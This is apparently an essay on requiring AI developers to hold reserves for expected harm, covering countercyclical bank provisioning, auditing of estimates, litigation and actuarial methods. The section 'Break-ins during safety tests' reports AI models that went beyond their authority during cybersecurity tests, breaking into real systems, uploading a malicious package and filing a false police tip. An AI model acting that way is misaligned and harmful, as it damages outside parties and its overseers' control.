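Jiménez, Ongena, Peydró and Saurina (2017) measured the effect on credit. The rule required larger reserves from some banks than others, depending on their loans, and the researchers could compare what different banks lent to the same firm. They found that an extra percentage point of buffer raised a bank's lending to firms in the crisis by about 9 percentage points. It also raised the firms' employment by 6 points and their chance of survival by 1 point. When Spain introduced the rule in good times, the affected banks lent less, but firms could easily borrow elsewhere.

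Spain also supplied the only evidence in the Basel Committee's review that separates the supply of credit from the demand for it. When banks there had to make a large, unexpected increase in reserves at the height of the downturn, they reduced the supply of credit and hurt borrowers. The timing of the expense mattered a great deal, because the reserves they had built before the slump supported lending.

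The buffers were still far too small for the collapse of the Spanish property market. In 2012 Spain had to ask other euro countries for up to €100 billion to rescue its banks. A formula based on average losses from past cycles cannot cover a slump much worse than those in its data. AI developers could not calculate that average, since their industry has not yet been through a cycle.

### After a serious AI incident

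For AI developers, the equivalent of a recession could be a single incident. Suppose one company's agents empty thousands of bank accounts. Every developer with similar agents would have to ask whether its own could do the same, and they might all raise their estimates of future harm in the same week. Customers would cancel contracts and investors would hesitate. If a rule required reserves for harm from future use, each company would report a large new expense just as its revenue and funding fell.

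Everyday errors, such as wrong refunds or deleted files, are fairly predictable once a developer has enough records, and a reserve for them would grow gradually with use. The first incident of a new kind would be a surprise, and the reserve would jump. The Chinese and Spanish evidence suggests that this would be the worst moment to add to a reserve. Loudis and Ranish's model supports this, since its dampening effect is strongest when losses are predictable.

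Critics could object that the jump in reserves would reduce safety work. A company short of money tends to cut staff who bring in no revenue, including safety researchers, which would leave fewer people to repair the fault that caused the alarm. The objection is strong if the rule requires cash, because a developer that must suddenly pay $1.6 billion into a ring-fenced fund cannot spend that money on engineers. An accounting reserve would reduce the safety budget only if lenders, investors or managers reacted to the lower profit, and Ertan's study suggests that managers might. But many investors would pull back after such an incident even without a reserve, so only the additional effect should be attributed to the reserve.

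Cutting back may be the right response with AI agents. Governments want banks to keep lending in a slump because most borrowers are sound and those borrowers' failure would make the slump worse. But when an incident shows that an AI agent is more dangerous than its developer thought, there is a good case for using that agent less until somebody fixes it.

When banks lend less, more firms fail, defaults rise and the banks need even larger reserves. For AI developers, the feedback can run the other way, because withdrawing a dangerous product reduces harm and therefore the reserve needed. But harm could increase if a developer keeps the product running and saves money on safety instead. The objection and the reply therefore differ mainly over whether a developer would cut dangerous products or safety spending.

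A reserve could influence that choice if the developer calculates it separately for each product. Suppose a developer expects next year's claims to cost $200 million for its chatbot and $800 million for its agents. After the incident elsewhere, it triples the estimate for agents to $2.4 billion. It could then choose among the following options.

| Response | Reserve | Change in profit compared with doing nothing |
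|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | $2.6 billion | – |
| Withdraw the agents | $0.2 billion | $2.4 billion higher, minus the lost earnings from agents |
| Spend $300 million on safeguards that halve the agents' harm | $1.4 billion | $0.9 billion higher |
| Cut $300 million from safety, which raises the agents' harm by a quarter | $3.2 billion | $0.3 billion lower |

In this example, the reserve makes safety work profitable within the year, and cutting that work shows up as a loss. Similarly, the Chinese banks cut lending most to their riskiest borrowers. A reserve set as a flat share of revenue would not have this effect, because the developer could reduce it only by selling less. The example assumes that the estimate depends on the developer's actions. If the developer could fire its safety team and leave the estimate at $2.6 billion, the cut would add $300 million to profit.

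The reply is weaker where people depend on the product. A hospital that uses an AI model to sort urgent cases could be worse off if the developer withdrew it overnight. A rival developer whose agents never had the fault would face the same alarm. Estimates may also stay too high for too long. The IASB's staff describe an experiment with 72 bank managers in which Du, Allini and Maffei (2022) found that managers were less willing to reverse a recorded loss after the risk had fallen if defaults around them were high. Customers might also move to developers the rule doesn't cover, as Spanish firms moved to less affected banks, and those developers could be less careful.

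A version of Spain's scheme could ease some of these problems. Developers would pay into a ring-fenced fund while revenue is growing fast, and after an incident they could draw on it only to compensate victims and repair the fault. Safety work would then have money when other funding ran short, and the developer could not use the fund to keep a dangerous product on the market. A regulator would have to set the payments largely by judgment, because there is no past cycle from which to calculate an average, and a large enough incident would still empty the fund.

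## Managers' discretion and auditors' judgment

A reserve rewards safety work only if the estimate behind it reflects the facts, and the managers who make that estimate have a personal interest in the result. The main check on them is the auditor, an outside accounting firm that examines the company's accounts and gives an opinion on them. But the auditor cannot confirm the cost of claims that have not yet been made with anyone, as it can confirm a bank balance with the bank.

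### Three ways to test an estimate

Auditors of companies listed in the United States follow *AS 2501*, a standard from their regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Many other countries use *ISA 540 (Revised)*, from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB). Both standards give auditors the same three approaches to testing an accounting estimate, alone or in combination.

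The developer in this example reserved $10 million on 31 December for harm that had already happened but had not led to claims. It expects two more claims for each one it has received so far.

The auditor can test how management reached the figure by checking the claims data, repeating the calculation and asking what supports the two-to-one ratio. Under AS 2501, an assumption deserves special attention if a small change in it greatly changes the result, if managers could easily bias it, if it rests on data that outsiders cannot observe, or if it depends on the company's own plans. The ratio meets at least the first two of these criteria.

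The auditor can also make an independent estimate. If the auditor uses other companies' claims to estimate a cost between $8 million and $14 million, the developer's estimate of $10 million is acceptable. The range must include only reasonable outcomes, so the auditor cannot widen it just to fit the developer's figure.

Finally, the auditor can look at what happened after the year ended, because auditors usually sign their opinion some weeks later. If claims for last year's harm already total $9 million by late February and are still arriving, a $10 million reserve is probably too low.

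The auditor must also look for a pattern across all of a company's estimates. Ten estimates may each be reasonable, but if all ten lean towards higher profit, management is probably biased.

### Lawyers' letters

To assess lawsuits against a company, auditors rely heavily on a letter from its outside lawyers. The company asks the lawyers to write directly to the auditors about each case, its likely outcome and the possible loss.

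American lawyers usually say little in these letters. They follow a 1975 American Bar Association policy, under which a lawyer normally predicts the outcome only if a loss is probable or remote. The policy defines both words narrowly. Lawyers worry that a frank opinion would lose its legal confidentiality and reach the plaintiff. They comment on a claim that nobody has made yet only if the company has identified it as one that someone will probably bring.

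An AI developer facing a new kind of suit will therefore often get no prediction from its lawyers, and its auditor will have little reason to insist on a reserve. Investors have long complained that they often learned too little about lawsuits before a loss occurred, and in 2008 FASB proposed that companies disclose more in the notes to their financial statements. Companies and their lawyers objected that plaintiffs would read the notes too, and FASB dropped the project in 2012.

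### How bank managers used their discretion

Accountants use "earnings management" for judgments that stay within the rules but are meant to make results look better. The IASB staff's 2023 literature review found mixed evidence on whether expected-loss rules such as IFRS 9 led to more of it. Oberson (2021) studied 69 banks in 24 countries and found that reserves followed profits more closely after IFRS 9, which suggests that managers were using them to smooth results. López-Espinosa and colleagues studied 293 banks in 74 countries and found no sign that banks used reserves to manage earnings or to meet capital requirements. Neither result is firm, and Oberson's data included only one year under the new rule.

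An experiment by Gomaa and colleagues (2019) suggests that managers' pay affects earnings management. Participants set reserves for unpaid customer bills under the old rule and the new expected-loss rule, with three bonus schemes. Under the expected-loss rule, reserves were larger and closer to what was needed. Earnings management did not increase when bonuses depended on profit over a whole economic cycle. It varied when bonuses rewarded short-term profit, but it did not cancel out the benefit of better reserves under any scheme.

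Outside pressure can matter as much as pay. The IASB's staff also describe a working paper on 326 Chinese banks, in which privately owned banks recorded losses earlier after the switch but state-owned banks did not, except those with little political influence. An AI developer that a government regards as a national champion might feel similar pressure to report that its risks are small.

### Choosing the model

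Managers can change a loss estimate greatly by choosing a different model, even if the data stay the same. In *Current expected credit loss procyclicality*, Breeden and Vaskouski applied a wide range of published models to the same mortgage data from Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two large US mortgage companies. They ran each model with the actual course of the economy, with a flat economy, and with one that returned to its average. The estimated losses varied dramatically between models but barely between economic scenarios. Some models produced larger reserves as early as 2006, while others did so only when the recession had arrived or even later.

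An auditor who concentrates on a bank's unemployment forecast could therefore miss the choice that matters most, the choice of method. Under AS 2501, if a company has found that different methods give very different results, the auditor must find out why it chose one and decide whether that choice was appropriate. But a company that tries only one method won't discover such differences, so the requirement won't apply.

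Managers also adjust what their models produce. *CECL Pulse Check* (2026), a KPMG survey of 31 US lenders in March 2026, found that about 26% expected these adjustments, known as qualitative factors, to make up more than a fifth of their reserve. A bank may have good reason to make them, such as a factory closure that its model cannot take into account. Some lenders with decades of data still rely on judgment for a large part of the reserve, and an AI developer would have to rely on it for much more.

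Discretion also makes reserves harder for outsiders to predict. *Current Expected Credit Loss (CECL) Model and Analyst Forecasts* (Bonsall, Schmidt and Xie, 2022) compares 205 US banks due to adopt CECL in 2020 with 140 smaller ones not due to adopt it until 2023. After adoption, analysts' forecasts of the adopting banks' loan-loss expense became less accurate, and analysts disagreed more. About one of the five or six analysts per bank stopped forecasting the expense.

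The pandemic began in the same quarter and could explain the result, although forecasts of the same banks' earnings before loan losses did not get worse and the deterioration lasted into 2021. Bonsall and colleagues acknowledge that the pandemic might have made expected losses in particular harder to predict. They also cite Gee and colleagues (2022), who found that the reserves banks recorded on the first day of CECL gave investors new information. The two findings are compatible because a reserve can be informative about current risk and still make next quarter's profit harder to forecast.

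### How well auditors cope

Auditors have trouble with estimates even in familiar industries. The IAASB's *Post-Implementation Review of ISA 540 (Revised)* (2026) gives recurring criticism from inspectors as one reason for revising ISA 540, the auditing standard on estimates. Inspectors found significant deficiencies in the work on estimates in about 16–22% of audits inspected over the five years to 2025, fewer than in the five years to 2020, according to a letter about the standard from the International Organization of Securities Commissions, or IOSCO (2026). IOSCO asked for more guidance on several basic tasks, including building an independent range for an estimate, using later events and weighing contradictory evidence.

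Inspection results for audits as a whole have been getting worse. The *Survey of Inspection Findings 2025* (2026) from IFIAR, an international group of audit regulators, reports at least one significant deficiency in 35% of inspected audits of listed companies, up from 26% in 2022. A deficiency means the auditor did not do the work properly, but the accounts may still be right.

US inspectors report the opposite trend. The share of inspected Big Four audits with serious deficiencies fell from 26% in 2023 to 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025, according to the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026). That title suggests the fall may not reflect better audits. Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements* notes that most of the regulator's board and its inspection programme had changed.

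Research suggests why auditors have trouble with estimates. Griffith, Hammersley and Kadous (2015) interviewed 24 experienced auditors and found that they tended to check management's model piece by piece without considering whether the estimate as a whole was reasonable. In an experiment they ran with Young the same year, auditors who were prompted to think more deliberatively made more use of contradictory evidence from elsewhere in the audit and were better at spotting an unreasonable estimate.

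An auditor who checked an AI developer's reserve estimate piece by piece might confirm that the claims data were complete and the arithmetic correct, but overlook a warning in an internal safety report that next month's agents will have access to customers' bank accounts.

### What an auditor could check at an AI developer

Some of the inputs to an AI reserve are ordinary business records. Others need expertise that accounting firms may not have.

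| Input | Evidence | Who could judge it |
|---|---|---|
| Claims filed and paid | Court records, settlements, payments | Auditor |
| Usage | Server logs, compared with invoices | Auditor |
| Incidents | Incident log, compared with support tickets and refunds | Auditor, with technical help on the cause |
| Share of the harm that the developer will owe | Contracts, rulings, past settlements | Lawyers |
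| Error rate of a new model | Test results, and how closely the tests resemble real use | AI specialists |
| Chance that a model enables a disaster | Safety tests and expert opinion | Safety specialists, with almost no past cases to compare |

The incident log requires the most work from the auditor because the danger is that incidents are missing from it. An auditor can pick 200 refunds and complaints at random and check whether the ones that describe real harm were logged. If 40 describe real harm but only 25 of those are in the log, the developer's count is too low by more than a third. This test misses people who were harmed but never complained.

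An estimate of next year's harm also depends on what the developer plans to do. For example, a developer might halve its reserve because it plans to add a safeguard in March. AS 2501 tells the auditor to consider whether the company has carried out similar plans before, has put this one in writing, and has the money and ability to carry it out. Auditors already ask these questions about plans to close factories, so they could ask them about safeguards.

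The chance of a disaster is much harder to audit. Suppose two specialists assess the developer in the earlier example, which could cause $500 billion of harm. If one puts the yearly chance at 1% and the other at 0.1%, the full expected harm is either $5 billion or $500 million. Auditors often ignore errors below about 5% of profit, which is $100 million for a company earning $2 billion. The two estimates differ by 45 times that amount, so almost any figure the developer chose would pass. A year without a disaster would not settle the disagreement, because its probability is 99% on one estimate and 99.9% on the other. This problem would arise only under an expected-loss rule.

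Auditors may hire specialists, but independent ones are scarce. Ramakrishnan makes this point about expert witnesses in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 law review article. Former employees of the big AI companies founded and largely staff many of the leading outside groups that test models, and Ramakrishnan thinks many of these people probably still own shares in those companies. The groups also need the developers' permission to access the models. An auditor who relied on them would have to ask the same questions about their independence that arise for expert witnesses.

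Developers could make the estimates even harder to check by using AI to produce them. IFAC (2026), the international federation of accountants' organisations, warns that "black box" models may make it harder for auditors to apply judgment and skepticism. Only 3% of KPMG's lenders were trying out advanced AI in their loss estimates, but AI developers would presumably be quicker to try it.

### Too little and too much

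A developer that is about to sell shares or renew a loan has a reason to reserve too little. But managers may also build up the hidden reserves that the incurred-loss rule was meant to limit. Arthur Levitt, then chair of the SEC, the US securities regulator, attacked these "cookie jar reserves" in a 1998 speech.

Suppose a developer earns $400 million before claims in its first year and $250 million in its second, and its models cause $50 million in claims each year.

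| | First-year profit | Second-year profit |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate reserve, $50 million each year | $350 million | $200 million |
| Too little, $10 million in the first year | $390 million | $160 million |
| Too much, $125 million in the first year | $275 million | $275 million |

In the last row, the developer releases the extra $75 million in the second year, and its reported profit no longer falls by 43%. In all three cases, total profit is $550 million and claimants receive the same amount.

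Developers that already make large losses could be tempted to reserve too much. A company that lost about $21 billion, as OpenAI did in 2025, could add $2 billion to its loss without surprising anyone, then release the reserve later to report its first profit sooner. Accountants call this a "big bath". People who care mainly about victims may not mind a reserve that is too large, but releasing it would mislead investors into thinking the company's models had become safer when only its estimate had changed.

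Auditors can catch both abuses by comparing last year's estimate with the claims that arrived. If the developer reserved $125 million and paid $50 million, it has to explain the difference, and three such years in a row would be hard to excuse. The comparison works for wrong refunds and deleted files but not for disasters, so a disaster reserve would be the easiest for managers to pad in good years and release in bad ones to raise profits.

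### The reserve as evidence in court

A plaintiff who sues a developer for negligence has to show that the developer could have foreseen the harm and did not take reasonable care. If the developer had recorded a $20 million reserve for harm from wrong medical advice, the plaintiff's lawyer could argue that it knew people would get hurt and had estimated what that would cost. The reserve could also support a claim for punitive damages, which courts add to compensation when a defendant consciously ignored a risk.

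A company's estimate of expected claims would be most damaging if its files also showed the cost of preventing them. For example, if it expected $20 million of claims and turned down a $5 million safeguard that would have prevented most of them, a jury could find negligence from those two numbers.

US courts have protected some reserve figures from disclosure but not others. In *Simon v. G.D. Searle* (1987), people suing over a contraceptive device wanted to see the manufacturer's reserves. A federal appeals court protected the figures for individual cases, because they revealed what the company's lawyers thought, but not the totals, which the company used for business planning. A reserve for expected harm from an AI model would be much more like the totals. Even if the developer had to disclose it, a judge may still keep it from a jury if the judge thinks it proves little or would be unfair.

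A reserve may add less to a developer's legal risk than it seems, because the developer has often disclosed the danger already. Anthropic's prospectus warns that its agents may delete data, and developers publish tests showing how often their models fail. A reserve would add a dollar figure to these disclosures. If every developer had to record one, having a reserve also wouldn't distinguish the company being sued from other developers. A large car maker expects some crashes each year, and few people would take that alone as proof that it was careless.

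### Would a duty to estimate help?

Ramakrishnan argues that liability discourages AI developers from investigating their own risks. A company that tests its product may find evidence that it causes harm, and the written results would show that the company knew. Bad publicity also discourages testing, but lawsuits make the problem worse. Makers of drugs and chemicals have the same reason not to test, but regulators often require them to test and report the results. Ramakrishnan thinks the problem is worse in AI because society depends on a few companies to discover dangers that nobody else can study.

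Ramakrishnan thinks switching from negligence to strict liability would not solve this. A plaintiff would no longer have to prove carelessness but would still have to prove that the model caused the harm, so evidence of causation would cost the company even more. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can log how people use it. If it publishes the weights instead, a victim of a cyberattack may never be able to show which model the attacker used, so the developer can end up paying less even though the release is riskier.

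There are two reasons to doubt that developers gain much by staying ignorant of their risks. A developer can cite its testing in its defence, as OpenAI did when it answered the Raine family's suit, and a company with no records would have little to show. Ramakrishnan also expects that a developer would invite punitive damages if it released a dangerous model and told a jury that it could not have reduced the risk.

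I expect a duty to estimate losses would help, at least for everyday harm. The developer would have to keep an incident log, and an auditor would ask about gaps. Claims for everyday harm arrive whether or not the company investigates, so a manager who refuses to look only postpones the expense.

For rare or new kinds of harm, the duty to hold reserves could discourage developers from looking for risks. Under a rule like IFRS 9, which does not demand information that is unduly costly to get, a developer would reserve for the risks it knew about. Suppose it has a reserve of $20 million and is considering a $5 million study of its agents. If the study finds a flaw that will cause another $40 million of claims, this year's profit falls by $45 million. If the developer skips the study, this year's profit doesn't change, and the claims may arrive after the chief executive has left.

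A regulator could reverse this incentive by requiring a high standard reserve for any product the developer has not properly tested. If the standard reserve were $100 million, the same study would let the developer reduce its reserve to $60 million, even with the bad news. Its profit would be $35 million higher after paying for the study. Accounting standards aim at neutral estimates, so they could hardly include a penalty like this. A safety regulator would have to impose it, separately from the published accounts.

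Ramakrishnan suggests that legislators could make a developer pay damages greater than the harm it caused if it had not taken reasonable steps to discover and disclose the harm, or had not hired competent independent investigators. After a catastrophe, directors and officers who had not hired such investigators could be personally liable. Ramakrishnan doubts that these penalties would fully overcome the incentive to avoid learning about harms, and concludes that the law must require developers to investigate and must give independent parties the power to check that they do. Laws in California and New York already require large developers to adopt safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but not to put a price on the risks.

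### Keeping the estimate confidential

IAS 37 has an exemption, with no equivalent in American rules, that might reduce the litigation problem. In "extremely rare" cases, a company may leave details of a provision or possible loss out of its notes if publishing them would seriously prejudice its position in a dispute. It must still describe the dispute in general terms, explain why it left the details out, and include the reserve in its balance sheet total. The exemption also does not stop a court from ordering the company to hand over its calculations.

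If many developers used the exemption, investors would learn very little. IOSCO already complains that companies describe their estimates in standard phrases when the rules call for specific figures and assumptions.

Developers could instead give the detailed estimate to a regulator in confidence and publish only a total. American banks can already show privileged documents to their supervisors without losing the right to withhold them from plaintiffs. AI developers would probably need a new law to get the same protection.

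Such a law should not hide the facts from people who have been harmed. After an aviation accident, US law keeps the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions out of suits for damages but generally lets lawyers use the facts its investigators collected. An AI law could similarly protect the developer's estimate of future losses but let courts see its incident logs and test results. Plaintiffs could then still use those records to prove what the company knew. The protection would help less if developers fear that the test results themselves will be used against them in court.

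A regulator that received these estimates could also compare them across developers, which no single company's auditor can do. If one developer put the chance that its model would be used in a serious cyberattack at 1 in 100, and a competitor with a similar model put it at 1 in 10,000, the regulator could ask both to explain their estimates.

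## Estimating losses from AI deployment

An auditor or regulator who doubts a developer's reserve needs something to compare it with. Insurers can compare a new estimate with past claims, and banks with decades of loan defaults. The public record of AI harms consists mainly of news stories and lawsuits, few of which show what the harm cost or who paid.

### 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits

The closest thing to a loss history for generative AI is a study that appeared in September 2026. *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* (Sellers, 1 October 2026) reports that the study covers 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits. These figures match those in *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence*, by Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson of RAND, an American research institute.

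*RAND Read The Filings* (Hinton, 2026) reports that Romanosky and Robinson read insurers' filings with state regulators, incident databases, federal lawsuit records and state laws. Of the 713 incidents they reviewed, 599 (84%) involved misinformation or deepfakes, which are fake images, video or audio of real people. Of the 249 lawsuits, 150 (60%) concerned intellectual property or how developers had trained their models.

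Frauds committed with AI and lawsuits over training don't help much in estimating a reserve for deployment. When a criminal uses a cloned voice to rob a pensioner, the criminal owes the money and the developer may owe nothing. The training lawsuits, such as the one Anthropic settled over copyright, concern what a developer did before it released the model. The remaining 114 incidents and 99 lawsuits cover everything else, from wrong medical advice to false statements to investors. Sellers notes that businesses that deploy AI barely appear in the data so far, and RAND cautions that the databases have not confirmed every incident.

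Lawsuit counts also vary by source. Gallagher Re, a reinsurance broker, found more than 700 generative AI suits in the United States between 2020 and 2025, according to Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* (2026). About 23% of them, or roughly 160, were patent and copyright claims, which is close to RAND's 150. The categories do not match exactly, but the two counts seem to differ mainly on the other suits, which matter most for a deployment reserve. Gallagher Re's count includes about 540 of these, while RAND's includes 99.

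### What incident databases leave out

Researchers mostly use three public databases, each with its own definition of an incident. The definitions below come from *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) and from the databases' operators.

| Database | What it includes | How it collects cases |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database (AIID) | Alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment | Editors select reports, mostly from the news |
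| AIAAIC Repository | Sudden public events that cause harm or could cause it | Editors select reports |
| OECD AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor | Actual harm, and hazards that could lead to harm | The monitor groups news reports about the same event |

Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, merged the three and removed duplicates, along with reports in the OECD monitor that involved no actual harm. This left 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and September 2026. They could match 1,901 of these with investor filings from before and after the incident, and the companies involved had themselves reported fewer than 2% of the 1,901.

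News outlets favour sudden and shocking events. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, notes that a slow harm such as emotional dependence on a chatbot rarely produces a single event to report. One product can also generate many incident entries, so 50 entries may reflect one fault.

A reserve needs a rate, such as injuries per million users, and a count of incidents does not provide one. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, point out that any such count mixes three quantities:

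recorded incidents = amount of use × harm per use × share of harm that gets reported

MIT's AI Risk Initiative counted 179 AI incidents in 2023 and 453 in 2025, a 2.5-fold increase. Over roughly the same period, ChatGPT's weekly users rose from 100 million to 800 million, according to OpenAI. If all AI use grew that fast and the share of incidents that were reported stayed the same, harm per user fell by about two thirds. If that share instead halved because journalists lost interest, harm per user fell by just over a third.

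Mengesha and colleagues tried to count conversations in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. They found two matching entries in the AI Incident Database for 2024 and 12 for 2025. But they estimated that the 12 entries represented between 10,014 and 110,025 cases, presumably because a few of them described many people. One drew on a statement by OpenAI about its users. The number of entries rose sixfold and the estimated number of cases rose at least 5,000-fold, but neither increase shows whether chatbots became more dangerous.

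Developers could estimate losses better from their own records than from public databases. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) observes that public databases hold only what people have published or volunteered, while developers and deployers can collect full data on their own systems. Outsiders can't calculate an incident rate from these data unless the developer shares them.

### What the harm costs

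Even a complete list of incidents would not show how much money to reserve. *AI Harmonics* (2025) points out that the OECD monitor, for example, records the type of harm but not its severity.

Insurers know what they have paid, but they rarely label claims as AI claims. Businesses name AI as their second-biggest risk in a ranking by the insurer Allianz, yet AI is not among the top 20 causes in claims data, according to *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says* (Hinton, 2026). Allianz believes that many AI losses are recorded under other headings, such as cyberattacks, product liability and suits against directors.

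Allianz now sorts AI losses into four types. AI may cause the harm directly, or it may be a major factor in a legal dispute, such as a suit over exaggerated claims about a company's AI. It may also make a crime larger, or make an ordinary outage worse because the company depended on it. A developer's reserve would cover mostly the direct type. Allianz's example of that type is a truck crash in which a driver-assistance system allegedly missed a vehicle in the blind spot. Allianz says a case like that could cost the industry about $100 million. The FBI puts AI-related cybercrime against Americans in 2025 at $893 million, but a developer might never have to pay for most of that harm.

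Companies' filings with the US securities regulator also suggest that developers will not pay for much of the recorded harm. Allmendinger and colleagues compared the 1,901 matched incidents with what the companies had told investors. The companies had disclosed the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but for 2% of incidents that harmed society, such as damage to the news or to elections. Harm spread thinly over a whole population seldom matters to investors because it seldom leads to a claim.

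### Frequency and severity

Insurers estimate future claims in much the same way as banks estimate loan losses:

expected loss = exposure × frequency × severity

Exposure is the amount of the risky activity, frequency is the number of claims per unit of exposure, and severity is the average cost of a claim. Multiplying the three gives the expected loss. For a fleet of 10,000 vans that has 5 crashes a year per 100 vans at $8,000 each, the expected loss is $4 million a year. A developer could estimate its losses from lost data the same way. If its agents complete 50 million tasks a year, one task in a million leads to a claim, and the average claim costs $40,000, it should expect 50 claims a year, costing $2 million in total.

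Ge and Zhu (2023), in *AI Liability Insurance With an Example in AI-Powered E-diagnosis System*, apply this to software that diagnoses COVID-19 from medical samples. The cost of a false positive is the healthy patient's lost work, which they calculate as the daily wage times the days of isolation times the 20% fall in output from working at home. At $200 a day for 10 days, that is $400. The total loss is then

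number of users × (loss from ordinary errors + loss from behaviour nobody can yet predict)

The company can reduce ordinary errors by collecting more training data. The second loss is an allowance for what people don't yet know about AI. Ge and Zhu expect it to shrink as people learn more, and suggest that premiums should fall with it. They also show why exposure matters so much, using a comparison in which software read a scan in 0.744 minutes and a doctor took 3.623. At those speeds, each machine running a faulty program can misdiagnose about five times as many patients in a day as a faulty doctor.

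### Claims that have not arrived yet

Multiplying the frequency of harm by its average severity gives the expected cost of next year's harm. Insurers often use the chain-ladder method to estimate the cost of harm that people have already suffered but not yet reported. It assumes that claims will arrive at the same pace as in earlier years.

The table shows three years of claims against a hypothetical developer, in millions of dollars. Each row is the year the harm occurred, and each column gives the total cost of claims received by that point. Figures in italics are estimates, and no claims arrive after the third year.

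| Year of harm | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 10 | 18 | 22.5 |
| Year 2 | 15 | 32 | *40* |
| Year 3 | 20 | *40* | *50* |

An actuary works out how much claims grow between columns. Claims for Years 1 and 2 grew from 10 + 15 = 25 in the first column to 18 + 32 = 50 in the second, a factor of 2. Claims for Year 1 then grew from 18 to 22.5 in the third column, a factor of 1.25. Year 2 claims should therefore reach 32 × 1.25 = 40, and Year 3 claims should reach 20 × 2 × 1.25 = 50. The developer has received $52 million of claims for Years 2 and 3 and expects $90 million in total, so it reserves $38 million for harm incurred but not reported.

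The calculation for Year 3 assumes that 40% of claims arrive within a year, as they did before. Claims received so far total $20 million. If lawyers have started to advertise for clients and 80% of claims have already arrived, the final cost is $25 million, with only $5 million still to come. If the newest product is an agent whose mistakes take customers longer to notice, and only 20% have arrived, the final cost is $100 million, with $80 million still to come.

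When insurers have little data on a new product, they often use the Bornhuetter–Ferguson method, which relies less on early claims. The actuary starts with an independent estimate of the year's final cost, perhaps from similar products, and reserves the share that normally comes from later claims. If the independent estimate for Year 3 is $60 million and 60% of claims are still to come, the reserve is $36 million. An unusually quiet or busy first year no longer distorts the result, but the developer needs a basis for the $60 million estimate.

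### Why past AI claims are a poor guide

These methods work for car insurance because next year's cars, drivers and courts will be much like this year's. AI developers, however, replace their leading models every few months, so a model may have been off the market for two years by the time three years of claims over it have arrived. A new model may make fewer of the old errors but introduce new kinds, so the margin for ignorance that Ge and Zhu expect to shrink can grow again with each release.

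People also change how they use the same model. A firm that used a chatbot to draft emails in January may be using it to approve refunds by June. Each error then costs more, even if the number of users stays the same.

A single fault can hurt many people at once. If a faulty update to a chatbot with 200 million users seriously injures one user in 100,000, it injures 2,000 people in the same week. If 20% of them receive $5 million each, compensation totals $2 billion. Risk & Insurance's *AI Liability Is No Longer a Future Problem for Risk Managers* describes such shared failures as the hardest AI risk for insurers, which helps explain the exclusions in ordinary business policies.

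Nobody can be sure, either, who will have to pay. The developer, the supplier of the data, the firm that built the product and the user can each blame the others. In an early case, a Canadian tribunal made the deployer, Air Canada, compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misled. But the law may be less uncertain than it looks. Insurance Business' *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* reports on a study of 559 US federal court opinions involving AI, which found that judges have mainly applied existing legal doctrines. Lawyers can therefore learn something from older cases about software and defective products, although insurers badly misjudged asbestos even with long records and settled law.

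### Break-ins during safety tests

In the summer of 2026, several developers disclosed a kind of harm that was missing from all claims histories. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic reported four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The company's report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) explains that testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

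Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests, as CNN and The Indian Express reported. In October, Anthropic disclosed further unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In one case from July, Claude submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site on unsolved murders, which Anthropic took two months to detect and report. *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (Ortutay, 2026) begins its list of such announcements with an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

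A chain-ladder table drawn up in June 2026 would have projected zero losses, because there were no claims to multiply. The frequency formula would have failed too, because a developer would probably have measured exposure by its number of users, but these models were harming outsiders while still in testing. The relevant exposure was the number of test runs that could reach the internet, which a developer would have been unlikely to count when setting a reserve.

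The direct costs were probably small, and Anthropic called the impact of the cases it disclosed in October minimal. The incidents are useful mainly as near misses. Actuaries now know that such incidents can happen at more than one company and that a developer may take weeks to notice. Safety tests could also have given some warning that claims data could not, since developers were already measuring how well their models could hack. A reserve for new kinds of harm would have to rely more on such tests and near misses than on past payments.

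### When the average depends on the largest losses

Frequency times severity also requires a stable average cost, and for some risks the average depends almost entirely on a few huge losses. Actuaries often describe these tail losses with the Pareto distribution. If the smallest loss is m, the chance that a loss exceeds some larger amount x is

chance of a loss above x = (m / x)^a

where a is the tail index. A lower index means that very large losses are more common. When a is above 1, the average loss is

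average = m × a / (a − 1)

If losses follow a Pareto distribution with a tail index of 1.5, the average loss is 3 times the minimum loss. With an index of 1.1, it is 11 times the minimum, and at 1 or below, it is infinite. For a minimum loss of $1 million, the average is therefore $3 million at an index of 1.5 and $11 million at 1.1.

| Tail index | Median loss | Average loss | Chance that a loss exceeds $100 million | Share of the average that comes from such losses |
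|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | $1.6 million | $3 million | 0.1% | 10% |
| 1.1 | $1.9 million | $11 million | 0.6% | 63% |
| 1.0 | $2.0 million | Infinite | 1% | – |

The median losses in the three cases are so close that a developer could not use everyday claims to tell which case it faces. Suppose the true index is 1.1 and the developer has records of 50 losses. There is a 73% chance that none of them exceeds $100 million, in which case the recorded losses will average about $4 million. The true average is $11 million, so the developer will reserve too little even though it has made no mistake with its data.

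The estimate improves slowly with more data. With 100 losses, a statistician could narrow an index of 1.1 only to a range of about 0.9 to 1.3. The average loss is a little over 4 times the minimum loss if the index is 1.3, but infinite if it is 0.9.

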